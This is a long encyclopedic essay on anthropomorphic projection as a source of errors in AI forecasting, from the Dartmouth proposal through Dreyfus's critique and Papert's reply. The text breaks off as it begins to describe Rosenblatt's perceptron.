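# Anthropomorphic projection as a recurring error in forecasts of artificial intelligence

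## What it means to project human thinking onto a machine

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what people use their minds for, such as playing chess, translating a letter or proving a theorem. Researchers, journalists and philosophers have forecast its progress since the 1950s, and many of their forecasts were either too optimistic or too pessimistic. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, recalls that Elon Musk, the head of the car maker Tesla, promised in 2019 that the company would have over a million fully self-driving cars a year later, but it did not. Some people wrongly believed, as late as about 2020, that no machine would ever draw a picture that a fairly savvy audience could mistake for human art.

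Anthropomorphic projection is one proposed explanation for errors in forecasts of artificial intelligence. It means predicting a machine's behavior by assuming that it works, succeeds or fails as a person would. The wider habit behind it is anthropomorphism, which the psychology paper *On seeing human* (2007) defines as the tendency to give nonhuman things humanlike characteristics, motives or emotions. Someone who thanks a cash machine is anthropomorphizing, but anthropomorphism matters here only when someone bases a prediction on it.

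### Forecasts, and four ways to project

A forecast is a checkable statement about what machines will or will not do, with or without a date. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses a similarly wide definition. It counts every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, including timetables and claims that something is impossible.

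Some arguments about AI have to be restated before anyone can test them. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own "Gödel sentence", a statement that a consistent formal system cannot prove about itself. This argument sets no limit on what a machine might do, so no machine could refute it. Armstrong and colleagues derive from it the weaker claim that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AIs, and this claim can turn out false.

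Projection takes four forms. The examples are invented.

- Projection of difficulty assumes that what is easy or hard for people is easy or hard for machines. "Any child can fold a shirt and few adults can do calculus, so robots will fold laundry long before a program does calculus."
- Projection of linked abilities assumes that a machine with one human skill, or with brain-like parts, has the other abilities that go with them in people. "It remembers case law better than any lawyer, so it could run the firm."
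- Projection of method assumes that a machine can do a task only in the way people do it. "Translators have to feel the sadness of a poem, so no program without feelings will translate one well."
- Projection of motives assumes that a machine will have human wants or feelings. "Once warehouse robots are clever enough, they will get bored and go on strike."

Projection of method tends to make forecasters too pessimistic, while projection of linked abilities tends to make them too optimistic. Projection of difficulty can do either, depending on the task. A forecast based on any of these projections can still be right by luck.

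### Why people reason from themselves

People predict other people largely by imagining themselves in the same position. *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (Epley, Keysar and colleagues, 2004) proposes that people start from their own view, adjust it in small steps, and stop at the first answer that seems plausible, usually too soon.

In the first experiment, 70 students read short stories about a man called Tom and then heard a message he had left on a friend's answering machine. In one story Tom had seen a comedian, and the message told the friend how hilarious the show was. Some students had read that Tom loved the show and others that he hated it, so the same recording came across as sincere or sarcastic. One group rated what Tom meant on a scale from −1 (sincere) to 1 (sarcastic), averaging 0.61 after the negative stories and −0.52 after the positive ones. A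 second group predicted how the friend, who knew nothing of the background, would take the message, and averaged 0.34 and −0.27.

The friend hears the same recording either way, so the second group's two averages should have been the same. Instead, the gap shrank from 1.13 to 0.61, which means the students made a little under half of the correction they needed. In further experiments, the bias grew under time pressure and shrank when accurate answers earned a reward.

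These results are about predicting other people, and one's own reaction is a sensible starting point for that. Epley and colleagues expect less of this anchoring when the other party is so different that one's own perspective seems irrelevant, and a computer might be such a case. The experiment therefore makes projection onto machines plausible but doesn't demonstrate it. Other researchers have since measured directly how people predict machine performance.

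*On seeing human* gives some reason to expect that the habit carries over. It proposes that people anthropomorphize more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to apply, when they want to explain or understand how something behaves, and when they want company. The first two conditions fit forecasters rather well. Someone asked in 1960 what a thinking machine would be like knew a lot about human thinkers but had no thinking machine to observe.

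### Programs with human names

Vocabulary also encourages this projection. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb "says" casts the program as a speaker with intentions. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra complained in *On anthropomorphism in science* that computing was "cursed by a rampant anthropomorphism" from the start, and gave as an example the title of an early popular book, *Giant Brains or Machines that Think*.

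The best-known warning came from an AI researcher, Drew McDermott, in 1976. His paper "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" attacked sloppy habits in the field, which he admitted to sharing, as Paine (2009) notes in a summary. One of these habits was the "wishful mnemonic", the practice of naming a piece of a program after what the programmer hopes it does. McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" until proven innocent, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He recommended calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone can be convinced that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

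Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, named one of their programs the General Problem Solver. McDermott blamed the name for "a lot of needless excitement" and proposed "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead, in a passage quoted on the C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* page.

A routine's name can spoil a forecast. Suppose a program answers ten questions about a story, and its author calls the routine UNDERSTAND. A person who understood the story could also answer an eleventh question, retell the plot and say why the ending is sad. Anyone who takes the name at face value will expect the program to do all of this, now or soon. They are projecting onto it a set of abilities that occur together in people, largely because of the name. If the routine were called G0034, nobody would expect it to retell the plot without first asking how it works.

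### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, included McDermott's point 45 years later among four fallacies meant to explain why AI researchers keep promising too much. Only one of the four is purely a case of projection.

The first is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that each success on a single task is a step toward a machine that can do everything. Mitchell cites the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and the text generator GPT-3, each of which was hailed as a first step. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. If the reasoning is that a person who plays superb chess must be clever in general, the belief is a projection, because it assumes that a machine's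 abilities are linked as a person's are. But somebody could hold the same belief on engineering grounds, say because one training method keeps working on new tasks, without comparing machines to people.

Mitchell's second fallacy, "easy things are easy and hard things are hard", projects human difficulty onto machines by assuming that what is easy or hard for people is the same for machines. The usual evidence against it is Moravec's paradox, the observation that seeing and walking were harder to give to machines than skills people find hard. Mitchell's recent example of the fallacy is a rule of thumb from the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who wrote in 2016 that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon.

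The third is the wishful mnemonic itself, which Mitchell extends to benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks researchers use to score and compare AI systems. One was called "General Language Understanding Evaluation". When programs beat the human score on tests with such names, headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading, although the tests covered only a limited version of reading and a program could often pass by exploiting statistical shortcuts. Because a misleading name is not itself a forecast, the wishful mnemonic is better described as a cause of projection than as a form of it.

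The fourth fallacy, "intelligence is all in the brain", differs from the others. It is the belief that a mind can do without a body or emotions. A forecaster who believes this assumes that machines need less of what humans have, which is hardly projection. One offshoot of this belief is projection, namely the expectation that hardware with the brain's capacity will, given suitable software, have the brain's abilities. Mitchell's counter-argument could also be criticized as projection. Mitchell doubts that a machine could be superintelligent without humanlike common sense, because human reasoning is tied up with emotion, selfhood and the body. But traits that always occur together in people might be separable in a machine. Mitchell says only that it is "not at all clear" that they can be separated, which is reasonable; a flat prediction that they cannot would be projection of method.

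Mitchell's remarks about what AI could not do describe the systems of mid-2021. Mitchell counted holding a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, considered the skills needed for charades far beyond any existing system, and called transferring learning to new situations an open problem. In the abstract of a December 2025 talk at the AI conference NeurIPS, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, Mitchell wrote that AI systems have exceeded human performance on many benchmarks meant to test humanlike abilities, but still struggle "in unhumanlike ways" on real-world tasks that call for the same abilities. The fallacies do not depend on the 2021 examples, since they concern how people reason about machines.

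### The sceptic's version

All four of Mitchell's fallacies explain forecasts that were too hopeful. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity, offer an account that covers the doubters as well. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* they set anthropomorphism beside an opposite mistake, mechanomorphism: predicting a machine from the stereotype of a rigid, literal, unthinking device. (The word has an older and different use. In animal studies, as Karlsson, in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, explains, it means attributing mechanical properties to things that are not machines.)

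They apply the distinction to arguments on their own side. The claim that AIs will resent their unpaid labour and take revenge is anthropomorphic, since nothing guarantees that an intelligent machine has the human circuitry for vengefulness. The claim that an AI will carry on with its task until everyone is dead, never knowing that people wanted something else, is mechanomorphic, because a machine good at predicting the world would know what people wanted. The film *The Matrix* makes both mistakes by portraying machines as coldly logical and therefore disgusted by human emotion.

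Yudkowsky and Soares argue that enthusiasts and sceptics make opposite mistakes from the same premise, that "if a mind works at all, then it must work like a human." Enthusiasts see that a machine works and conclude that it must be humanlike, while sceptics see that it is not humanlike and conclude, by the contrapositive, that it cannot work. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the sceptic to someone who expects a robotic arm to fail because it contains no blood. A human arm would fail without blood, but a robotic arm doesn't need it. Their main example is Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion who in 1989 ruled out ever losing to a computer.

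The argument is right about the sceptic who says that a design is not humanlike and so cannot work, but not about every sceptic. That sceptic takes the premise from the stereotype of the machine and reaches the conclusion by projecting human methods onto it. Someone who says that a program will fail because the number of positions it must search grows too fast has assumed nothing about people. A more cautious sceptic might say that humans are the only known example of a certain ability, so a design without their equipment is unlikely to succeed. This still relies on the human case, but as a bet made in ignorance it is much more reasonable than claiming that a design must be humanlike to work. The image of an AI that blunders on like a runaway lawnmower is purely mechanomorphism and involves no hidden assumption about human thinking.

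### A test for old forecasts

Since a forecast can fail for many reasons, finding a human-like assumption somewhere near a failed one proves little. Three questions help to tell whether the assumption did the damage:

1. What did the forecaster claim, and when?
2. What reason did the forecaster give at the time?
3. Does the forecast still follow if one removes the human-like assumption?

Ng's 2016 rule treats a task as easy to automate because a person can do it in less than a second. Without the assumption that what is quick for people is easy for machines, the rule has no basis for singling out those tasks. If the rule also summarized which commercial projects had succeeded, that evidence would still support part of it. Checking whether a forecast holds up without the assumption matters most when the forecaster has several reasons. For example, someone who expected robot butlers by 2000,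 partly because butlering looks easy and partly because a manufacturer had announced a delivery date, might have made the same forecast from the announcement alone.

The assumption itself then gets one of three grades. It is *stated* if the forecaster's own words contain it, as Ng's do. It is *inferred* if later readers supplied it. It is *absent* if the forecast does without it, as when someone extends a chart of computing power by ten years with no theory of how a machine thinks. (This last method is trend extrapolation.)

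Inferred assumptions need the most care. Armstrong and colleagues think it legitimate to reconstruct assumptions that a forecaster made unconsciously, provided that the aim is to find the real disagreement and not to score points. But once a forecast has failed, an ingenious reader can nearly always find some human-like premise to blame, so an inferred assumption is weaker evidence than a stated one. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, say that their account of what Kasparov was thinking is a guess.

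### Hindsight bias

The test also requires reasons given at the time, because memory is unreliable. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was predictable after learning what it was. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) studied this bias using President Nixon's 1972 trips to Peking and Moscow. According to the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, 119 people estimated the probability of fifteen possible outcomes for each trip. When they were asked afterwards to recall their estimates, their recollections had shifted toward what actually happened. *Looking Backward And Forward on Hindsight* (Bernstein et al., 2016) reports, for instance, that people who had thought Nixon was unlikely to meet Mao later recalled having thought it likely.

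Hindsight bias is modest on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. The effect does not appear every time. For a related experiment that Fischhoff published in 1975, the replication database FORRT lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failures. Still, even a modest bias is enough to disqualify a memoir in which a scientist recalls having always known that computers would win at chess, so only words written or recorded before the outcome can count as the forecast.

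Readers of old forecasts are prone to the same bias, which makes past errors look sillier than they were. SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970, moved simulated blocks around in response to typed English. Told to find a block taller than the one it was holding and "put it into the box", it replied that it took "it" to mean the taller block, and did as asked. The essay *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias* argues that outsiders naturally read an intelligence into such replies, while insiders, who knew how simple the program was, drew the subtler conclusion that understanding must be simpler than anyone had supposed. They were wrong, but the main evidence against them, the same approach's later failure outside the simulated blocks, did not yet exist in 1970.

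## The founders' forecasts and Hubert Dreyfus's reply, 1955 to 1973

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a plan for a summer workshop. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten men spend two months of 1956 at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, trying to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could solve, and improve themselves. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky were young mathematicians, and their fellow organisers were Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed IBM's 701 computer, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The four based their plan on the conjecture that learning, or "any other feature of intelligence", could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

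The founders' forecast was more modest than its reputation suggests. They expected "a significant advance" on one or more of the problems if the right people worked on them for a summer. They speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words by rules, but admitted that nobody had formulated this idea precisely or worked out examples. They were more confident that programming was a bigger obstacle than hardware. Existing computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, they wrote, but the main problem was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". Computers of the time included the IBM 701, which had 73,728 bits of memory, or nine kilobytes. Armstrong and colleagues point out that anyone who expected AI from such computers was assuming that most of the brain's processing was wasted.

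The conjecture concerns only what is possible in principle and sets no deadline, so slow progress could not refute it. The forecasts that made the founders look foolish came later.

### Simon and Minsky in context

In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do." Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources, found this one in a passage about the division of labour. Simon was applying the economic doctrine of comparative advantage, under which people keep the jobs where machines outdo them least, even if machines can do every job. He expected people to hold on longest to work that requires flexibility in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and to some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service.

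Muehlhauser's conclusion that Simon may not have been predicting human-level AI at all seems too generous. The context qualifies Simon's forecast about jobs, but not his technical claim, which was false in 1980. At least in this passage, Simon did not rank tasks by how hard people find them. He put driving a digger among the last jobs that machines would take over, though most people find it easier to learn than higher mathematics.

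Minsky was also optimistic. In 1961 he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and in 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" few parts of the intellect would remain outside the machine's realm. His reason in 1967 was that machines already played games, learned to play them, handled abstract mathematical problems and dealt with some ordinary language. Only people had done these things before, and he expected machines to do the rest as well. By the 1990s, a generation later, machines still could not do most of what remained.

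The most extravagant forecast attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In November 1970 the magazine *Life* quoted him as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. According to the histories Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky vehemently denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up". The journalist, Brad Darrach, was careless. He misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot his article was about, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote as if he had watched Shakey hurry from office to office, although one of the robot's builders said the laboratory was changing computers at the time and never gave him a demonstration.

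Minsky later said that he had really believed in something like "four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser could find no trace of this claim before 1981, so it is no better evidence of what Minsky thought in 1970 than Darrach's article is. The forecast to judge him by is the one he published himself in 1967.

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field on how long it would take to build computers with the intelligence of a human adult. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, instead list 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25 percent for five, ten, 20, 50 and more than 50 years. These add up to only 62, so they are probably head counts, and 19 and 25 people out of 60 would make 32% and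 42%.

Only about a quarter of the respondents were as optimistic as Minsky had been five years earlier. Some may have been more hopeful in 1960 and changed their minds, since the field had had several disappointments by 1972. The 42% were the most accurate, because in 2022, fifty years after the poll, no machine could do everything that an adult can. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered thought it negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial.

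### Did human difficulty mislead the founders?

Armstrong and colleagues think the Dartmouth group went wrong by trusting human intuitions about which tasks are hard. By 1955 computers could do complicated mathematics that only very skilled people could do before, so there seemed no reason to suspect that parsing an English sentence, which every child can do, would be much harder. Armstrong and colleagues conclude more generally that reasoning about AI in human terms is "a very poor guide" to the time and effort a problem will take.

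This would be projection of difficulty. It is plausible, but the proposal contains no ranking of easy and hard tasks, and no argument from what computers could already do to what ought to be simpler. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their reconstruction is somewhat subjective and may not match what the group was thinking. They also suggest that the organisers, who had a long record of getting useful results from simple models of complicated problems, expected this approach to work again. That expectation would have produced the same forecast without any assumption about what humans find difficult, so the Dartmouth proposal is weak evidence for projection.

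MIT's summer vision project of 1966 looks like a better case. Seymour Papert, a mathematician in Minsky's group, planned for students and other summer workers to build a large part of a system that would separate the objects in a picture from the background and then name them. People do this at a glance, but researchers worked on the problem for decades. Presumably nobody would give a summer team a task they thought was among the deepest in the field. Even so, Papert gave a practical reason for choosing it: the job could be split into pieces that people could work on separately. So the assumption is again inferred, though the plan makes the inference more convincing here.

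Researchers had already repeatedly underestimated how hard it would be to build machines that read print, something literate adults do effortlessly. As Hubert Dreyfus recounted in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the translation researcher Edwin Reifler predicted in 1957 that a device able to read a whole page at a glance was about two years away. In 1959 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel wrote that, by the best estimates, a reliable and versatile print reader was five years away. By 1963 another expert, Anthony Oettinger, expected such machines to handle only very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript, for the foreseeable future.

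### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec stated the paradox in 1988. In a passage that Mitchell quotes, he wrote that computers can fairly easily reach adult level at checkers and on intelligence tests, but that it is harder to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

Hans Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. The parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement contain the results of a billion years of trial and error. Deliberate reasoning is "the thinnest veneer of human thought", and works only because this older, mostly unconscious machinery supports it. People are "prodigious Olympians" at seeing and moving, so they do not notice how much work it takes. Arithmetic feels hard because humans are bad at it, but it is simple for a machine without that handicap. In his view, the effort a person feels reflects how well evolution has equipped people for a task,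 not how much computation the task needs.

Minsky added that "we're least aware of what our minds do best," which is a separate obstacle. A programmer can recall how to do long division and write down the rules, but nobody can recall how they recognize a chair. This matters most when people write the rules by hand, and less when a machine learns from examples. That is roughly what happened in vision. By 2021 Mitchell was counting image recognition among the successes of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large collections of data.

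Robots have been slower to benefit, probably in part because the web has far more labelled pictures than recorded hand movements. By 2025 driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities. That October, the company 1X began taking orders for a household robot and planned to have human operators steer it remotely through chores it had not learned. Moravec's paradox therefore still applied reasonably well to housework in 2025, but no longer to recognizing objects in photographs.

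The paradox has a weakness as a forecasting rule because an ability's evolutionary age does not reliably predict how hard it is to program either. Language is far younger than sight, yet programmers failed for decades to reproduce conversation. A 1962 passage by the British mathematician I. J. Good, quoted by Muehlhauser, provides an even better caution. Good reasoned that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only about a million were in human form. He concluded that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, even though a lizard is "totally unable to play draughts". A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with an infant Newton's only a little more than that.

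Good made Moravec's argument 26 years before Moravec's book, and he guessed that the developments he described would happen in 1978. He avoided projecting human difficulty onto machines, but his forecast was still wrong, because he could know that building a lizard was the hard part without knowing how long it would take.

### Shannon's two forecasts

Shannon made the most careful of the early forecasts at a panel discussion in 1961, which Muehlhauser quotes at length. He began with a friend's chart that arranged computer scientists by their views, from those who saw computers as glorified slide rules to those who thought computers were already close to thinking. The friend had put Shannon "a little left of center", slightly toward the second group.

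Shannon then examined the comparison with the brain. He reasoned that a computer can imitate any other machine, so if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate it exactly. But the imitation may be very slow, and somebody must first describe the brain in complete detail, which nobody could do. He also listed differences between the two. Computers had precise wiring, and one wrong connection could ruin a calculation, while the brain's connections looked rather random and it kept working after many parts failed. Computers did one small operation at a time, but many neurons are active at once. Most computers were either digital or analogue, and the nervous system seemed to mix the two.

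From this he concluded that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which no single component has a simple job and groups of components perform each function. He thought the hardware would probably exist within a decade, but that people might find the design very difficult to invent.

This forecast does not depend on machines being like people. Shannon derived the strengths and weaknesses of existing computers from how they worked, and he placed "pattern recognition, judgment, insight" among the weaknesses. He used the brain as a model for the new machine he suggested, but he said only that efficient machines "may require" such a design. His suggestion about the machine's organisation has held up well, since modern neural networks spread functions over many units. He was too doubtful about the kind of computer that could support this organisation, because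 these networks are themselves programs and run on digital chips with exact wiring.

Shannon sounds less cautious in a film that Mitchell quotes, also dated 1961, than he did on the panel. In the film he "confidently" expected laboratories to produce, in 10 or 15 years, something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame". This is hard to reconcile with Muehlhauser's impression that Shannon did not consider human-level AI plausible within the next few decades. The film and panel statements are not quite contradictory, since the robots of science fiction were often not very intelligent, and on the panel he had thought that suitable hardware was close. But on the panel he made success depend on solving an open design problem, and in the film he dropped that condition. In 1963 he was cautious again, writing that what to do if machines became smarter than people and started to take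 over was a bridge "a long way in the future", and that people might never have to cross it. Citing either the panel or the film alone would therefore misrepresent how careful a forecaster he was.

### Dreyfus's case against the programs of 1965

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus became the most famous early critic of AI. His brother Stuart worked with computers at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, and RAND hired Dreyfus through him to assess its work on AI (Brey 2001). His report opens with a survey of four areas: games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition.

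Dreyfus found that early success was followed by unexpected trouble in nearly every area of the research. In 1957 a program called the Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous logic textbook. A later program proved simple theorems in geometry, and in 1960 its author wrote that few experts would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years, but this did not happen. In translation, researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, and five government agencies then spent about 16 million dollars over ten years without getting good translations. The exception was pattern recognition, which had no easy early successes.

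This record alone would have justified some pessimism, but Dreyfus also tried to explain it by naming three things people do that programs did not.

Dreyfus called the first *fringe consciousness*, by which people take account of information without attending to it. The front of a familiar house looks thicker than a stage façade because the viewer is marginally aware of the rooms behind it. He argued that chess players similarly notice a promising part of the board before they calculate anything. Programs had to examine possibilities one at a time, and the number of possibilities explodes in a complicated problem.

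The second is the ability to tell what is essential from what is accidental. Simon and Allen Newell had compared their General Problem Solver with a person who solved the same logic problem while thinking aloud. At one point the person saw that a new step would merely undo an earlier one, and went back to correct the earlier step. Nothing in the program corresponded to this. In related work on planning, Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw sorted twelve logical operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus noticed that the three men had used their own insight to do this sorting before the programming started, which left the program only the search.

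The third ability is *ambiguity tolerance*. "Stand near me" can mean pressing up close when said to a child in a crowd, or standing a mile away when said to a fellow scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. People use the situation to make the phrase only as precise as they need. A computer of the time needed an unambiguous instruction. Dreyfus thought that recognizing a face or an artist's style takes all three abilities at once.

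Dreyfus attributed the researchers' continued confidence to what he called the associationist assumption, the belief that all thinking consists of simple, separate steps like those of a digital computer. If the brain produces intelligence that way, then the right program must be able to do so too, and every failure means only that a better program is needed. Newell and Simon did write of "a growing body of evidence" that the brain's elementary processes closely resemble a computer's. Dreyfus replied that this evidence consisted of the programs themselves, and that the assumption was supposed to explain why their behaviour did not match that of humans.

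If Dreyfus was right, the founders made the opposite mistake to the one Armstrong and colleagues describe. They first assumed that people work like machines, then concluded that machines could do what people do. The effect is similar, because the prediction still depends on a supposed likeness between the two, but the founders arrived at that likeness by oversimplifying people.

Dreyfus also attacked the way AI researchers measured progress. Two editors of a well-known anthology had defined it as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". By that standard, he wrote, climbing a tree would count as progress toward the moon. His brother Stuart made the same comparison with a monkey. Dreyfus later called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a term that Mitchell traces to Bar-Hillel. The comparison assumes that AI, like the tree climber, was on a path that could not reach its goal. Small early advances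 sometimes do lead to the goal, as when aeroplanes that flew a few hundred metres were followed by ones that crossed the Atlantic. Dreyfus therefore needed a separate argument that AI could not advance in the same way.

### From "these programs" to "digital computers"

For about the first two thirds of the report, Dreyfus criticized a particular style of programming. He then conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical device, presumably including the brain, though nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. Even without such a simulation, he had given no reason why computers could not process the same information as people "in their own way". How far faster machines and cleverer programs could go was a matter for experiment. He suspected that the limit was near, but he had not shown that there was one.

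Dreyfus then turns from how machines process information to which information they can receive. He argues that the human forms of processing are indispensable because they "alone provide access to information inaccessible to a mechanical system". He supports this with three arguments.

1. **Too many facts.** Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its age, its jockey and its past results. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might just have fought with the owner. If a machine checks every fact that could matter, it never finishes. If it leaves some out, it will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person, who keeps such possibilities on the fringe of consciousness.
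2. **Plans for making plans.** A messy problem needs somebody to decide what is essential before the search begins. A program that makes this decision faces a messy problem of its own, so it needs another program above it, and so on without end, unless a person steps in.
3. **Circular context.** The meaning of a word depends on its context, and the context consists of other words. A machine that needs every meaning fixed has to fix them all before it can fix any.

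Dreyfus argued that people escape all three traps because they can leave things vague, which a digital computer "by definition" cannot do. He therefore divided intelligent activity into four areas and declared one of them "totally intractable" for digital computers. This area included the everyday use of language, riddles, translation that depends on understanding, and the recognition of varied and distorted patterns. He thought it would require an entirely different sort of machine, for which the only existing prototype was the human brain.

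The step from programs to computers fails for a reason found in Dreyfus's own report. He had pointed out earlier that a computer can calculate the equilibrium of a chemical solution in discrete steps, although the solution itself takes no such steps to reach it. By the same reasoning, a computer whose circuits work in discrete steps can carry out a process that does not consist of checking separate facts. A neural network trained on text is a program on a digital computer, but it has no list of relevant considerations to work through. Every word of its input can affect how it handles every other word, and it never has to fix one meaning permanently before it moves to the next.

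Another problem with the horse race example is that a bettor who has never heard about the allergy is not aware of it, even on the fringe of consciousness. The argument shows that a machine with limited time will sometimes miss something that matters, but so will a person. Dreyfus also allowed that a machine restricted to the usual facts might beat the average handicapper.

### Papert's reply and the later verdicts

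Papert wrote the fullest reply to Dreyfus, two years after planning the summer vision project. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), he accused Dreyfus of getting his facts "almost always wrong" and of classifying as impossible some programs that a beginner could write. Much of the memo is abuse, but several of its objections are good.

Papert objected that Dreyfus treated the failure of one method as proof that a problem has no solution. When Dreyfus discussed finding an item in a long list, for example, he wrote as if a computer could only check every entry in turn. Papert also complained that Dreyfus never asked about quantities. Even if the computers of the first decade were too weak for these tasks, a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might not be. In hindsight, this was a very good point to raise. By a comparison that Muehlhauser cites,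 a 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704. Minsky had argued on the 1961 panel that the 704 might already be clever enough if it had more memory.

Papert's most important objection was that introspection cannot show how a machine must work "to obtain the same end result", or even show much about how the brain works. Playing chess does not feel like running a program, and this makes a chess program seem less plausible than it should. Although Papert was one of the optimists, his objection was a clear early warning against projection of method.

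Papert's argument was weaker when he flatly denied that AI was stagnating. He rightly objected that Dreyfus relied on old papers and never said how to measure progress. But Papert did not foresee, as Dreyfus did, how hard the larger goal would be. Most AI researchers had begun to realize this by the early to mid 1970s, according to the histories that Muehlhauser read.

Later readers have mostly sided with Dreyfus. Muehlhauser, who had expected a poor argument by an uninformed philosopher, came to think that the 1965 criticisms were "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". Muehlhauser also found that AI researchers hardly answered the criticisms, and often misrepresented them when they did. Armstrong and colleagues call Dreyfus's predictions "astoundingly prescient", and especially praise his account of ambiguity and the pattern he described of early success followed by disappointment.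 They add that Dreyfus, an outsider with no background in computing, proved more reliable than the Dartmouth group, although on paper the group should have been far more reliable.

Both verdicts come with reservations. Armstrong and colleagues fault Dreyfus for taking his claims to extremes, and note that digital computers had since won at chess, translated most passages understandably and beaten people at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Muehlhauser defends him on this point, suggesting that by "digital computer" Dreyfus meant one programmed with the methods of the 1960s.

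That reading fits the middle of the report but not the end, where Dreyfus contends that machines for the intractable area "could not be digital computers" and tells researchers to think in the long run of "non-digital automata". A writer in The New York Review of Books also took him to mean that no computer could conceivably imitate the human abilities he had named. Two years later, according to Papert, Dreyfus argued that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its table-tennis robot had won 13 of 29 matches against human players.

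### Was it projection of method?

Dreyfus made two forecasts, and they differ in how well they hold up without the comparison to humans. The first was that extending the programs of 1965 would not lead to general intelligence. It rests on the record of stalled projects and on how quickly the number of possibilities grows in any large search. Neither reason depends on how people think, and the forecast was right.

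The second forecast, that no digital computer would ever handle everyday language or varied patterns, depends on the premise that only human forms of processing can do so. Dreyfus stated this premise openly. By the test for old forecasts, his reliance on it is projection of method, and it made the forecast wrong.

In Dreyfus's defence, he gave three arguments for his view that machines must think as people do, rather than simply assuming it. The arguments can be read as requirements for a machine that copes with ordinary life. It must be sensitive to context, pick out what matters and tolerate ambiguity. Modern neural networks do all of this to some degree, which is arguably why they succeeded where the programs of the 1960s failed. On this reading, Dreyfus was right about what a machine would need but wrong to think that a digital computer could not have it. He pictured the computer as a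 device that can only check explicit facts one by one, which is a stereotype of the machine and a case of mechanomorphism.

The defence supports the requirements but not Dreyfus's repeated use of the word "uniquely" to describe them. By calling context and relevance *uniquely human* forms of processing, he implied that a machine could meet the requirements only if it were built like a human brain. Shannon, whom he quoted with approval, had considered the same weaknesses four years earlier and asked what sort of machine might overcome them.

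## The perceptron and the promise of a machine like a brain, 1958 to 1986

When Shannon suggested in 1961 that recognizing patterns might take a machine organized more like a brain, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had already been working on one for several years. He called it the perceptron and developed it at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, with support from the US Navy. It is an ancestor of the neural networks behind today's AI.

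### How a perceptron learns

Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, described a machine with three kinds of unit. Sensory units respond to light on a grid called the "retina". Each association unit receives signals from a random selection of sensory units and switches on if their total reaches a threshold. Response units combine the signals from the association units and give the answer.

The basic part is the threshold unit. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. With two inputs x1 and x2, weights w1 and w2 and threshold t, it outputs 1 exactly when w1x1 + w2x2 > t.

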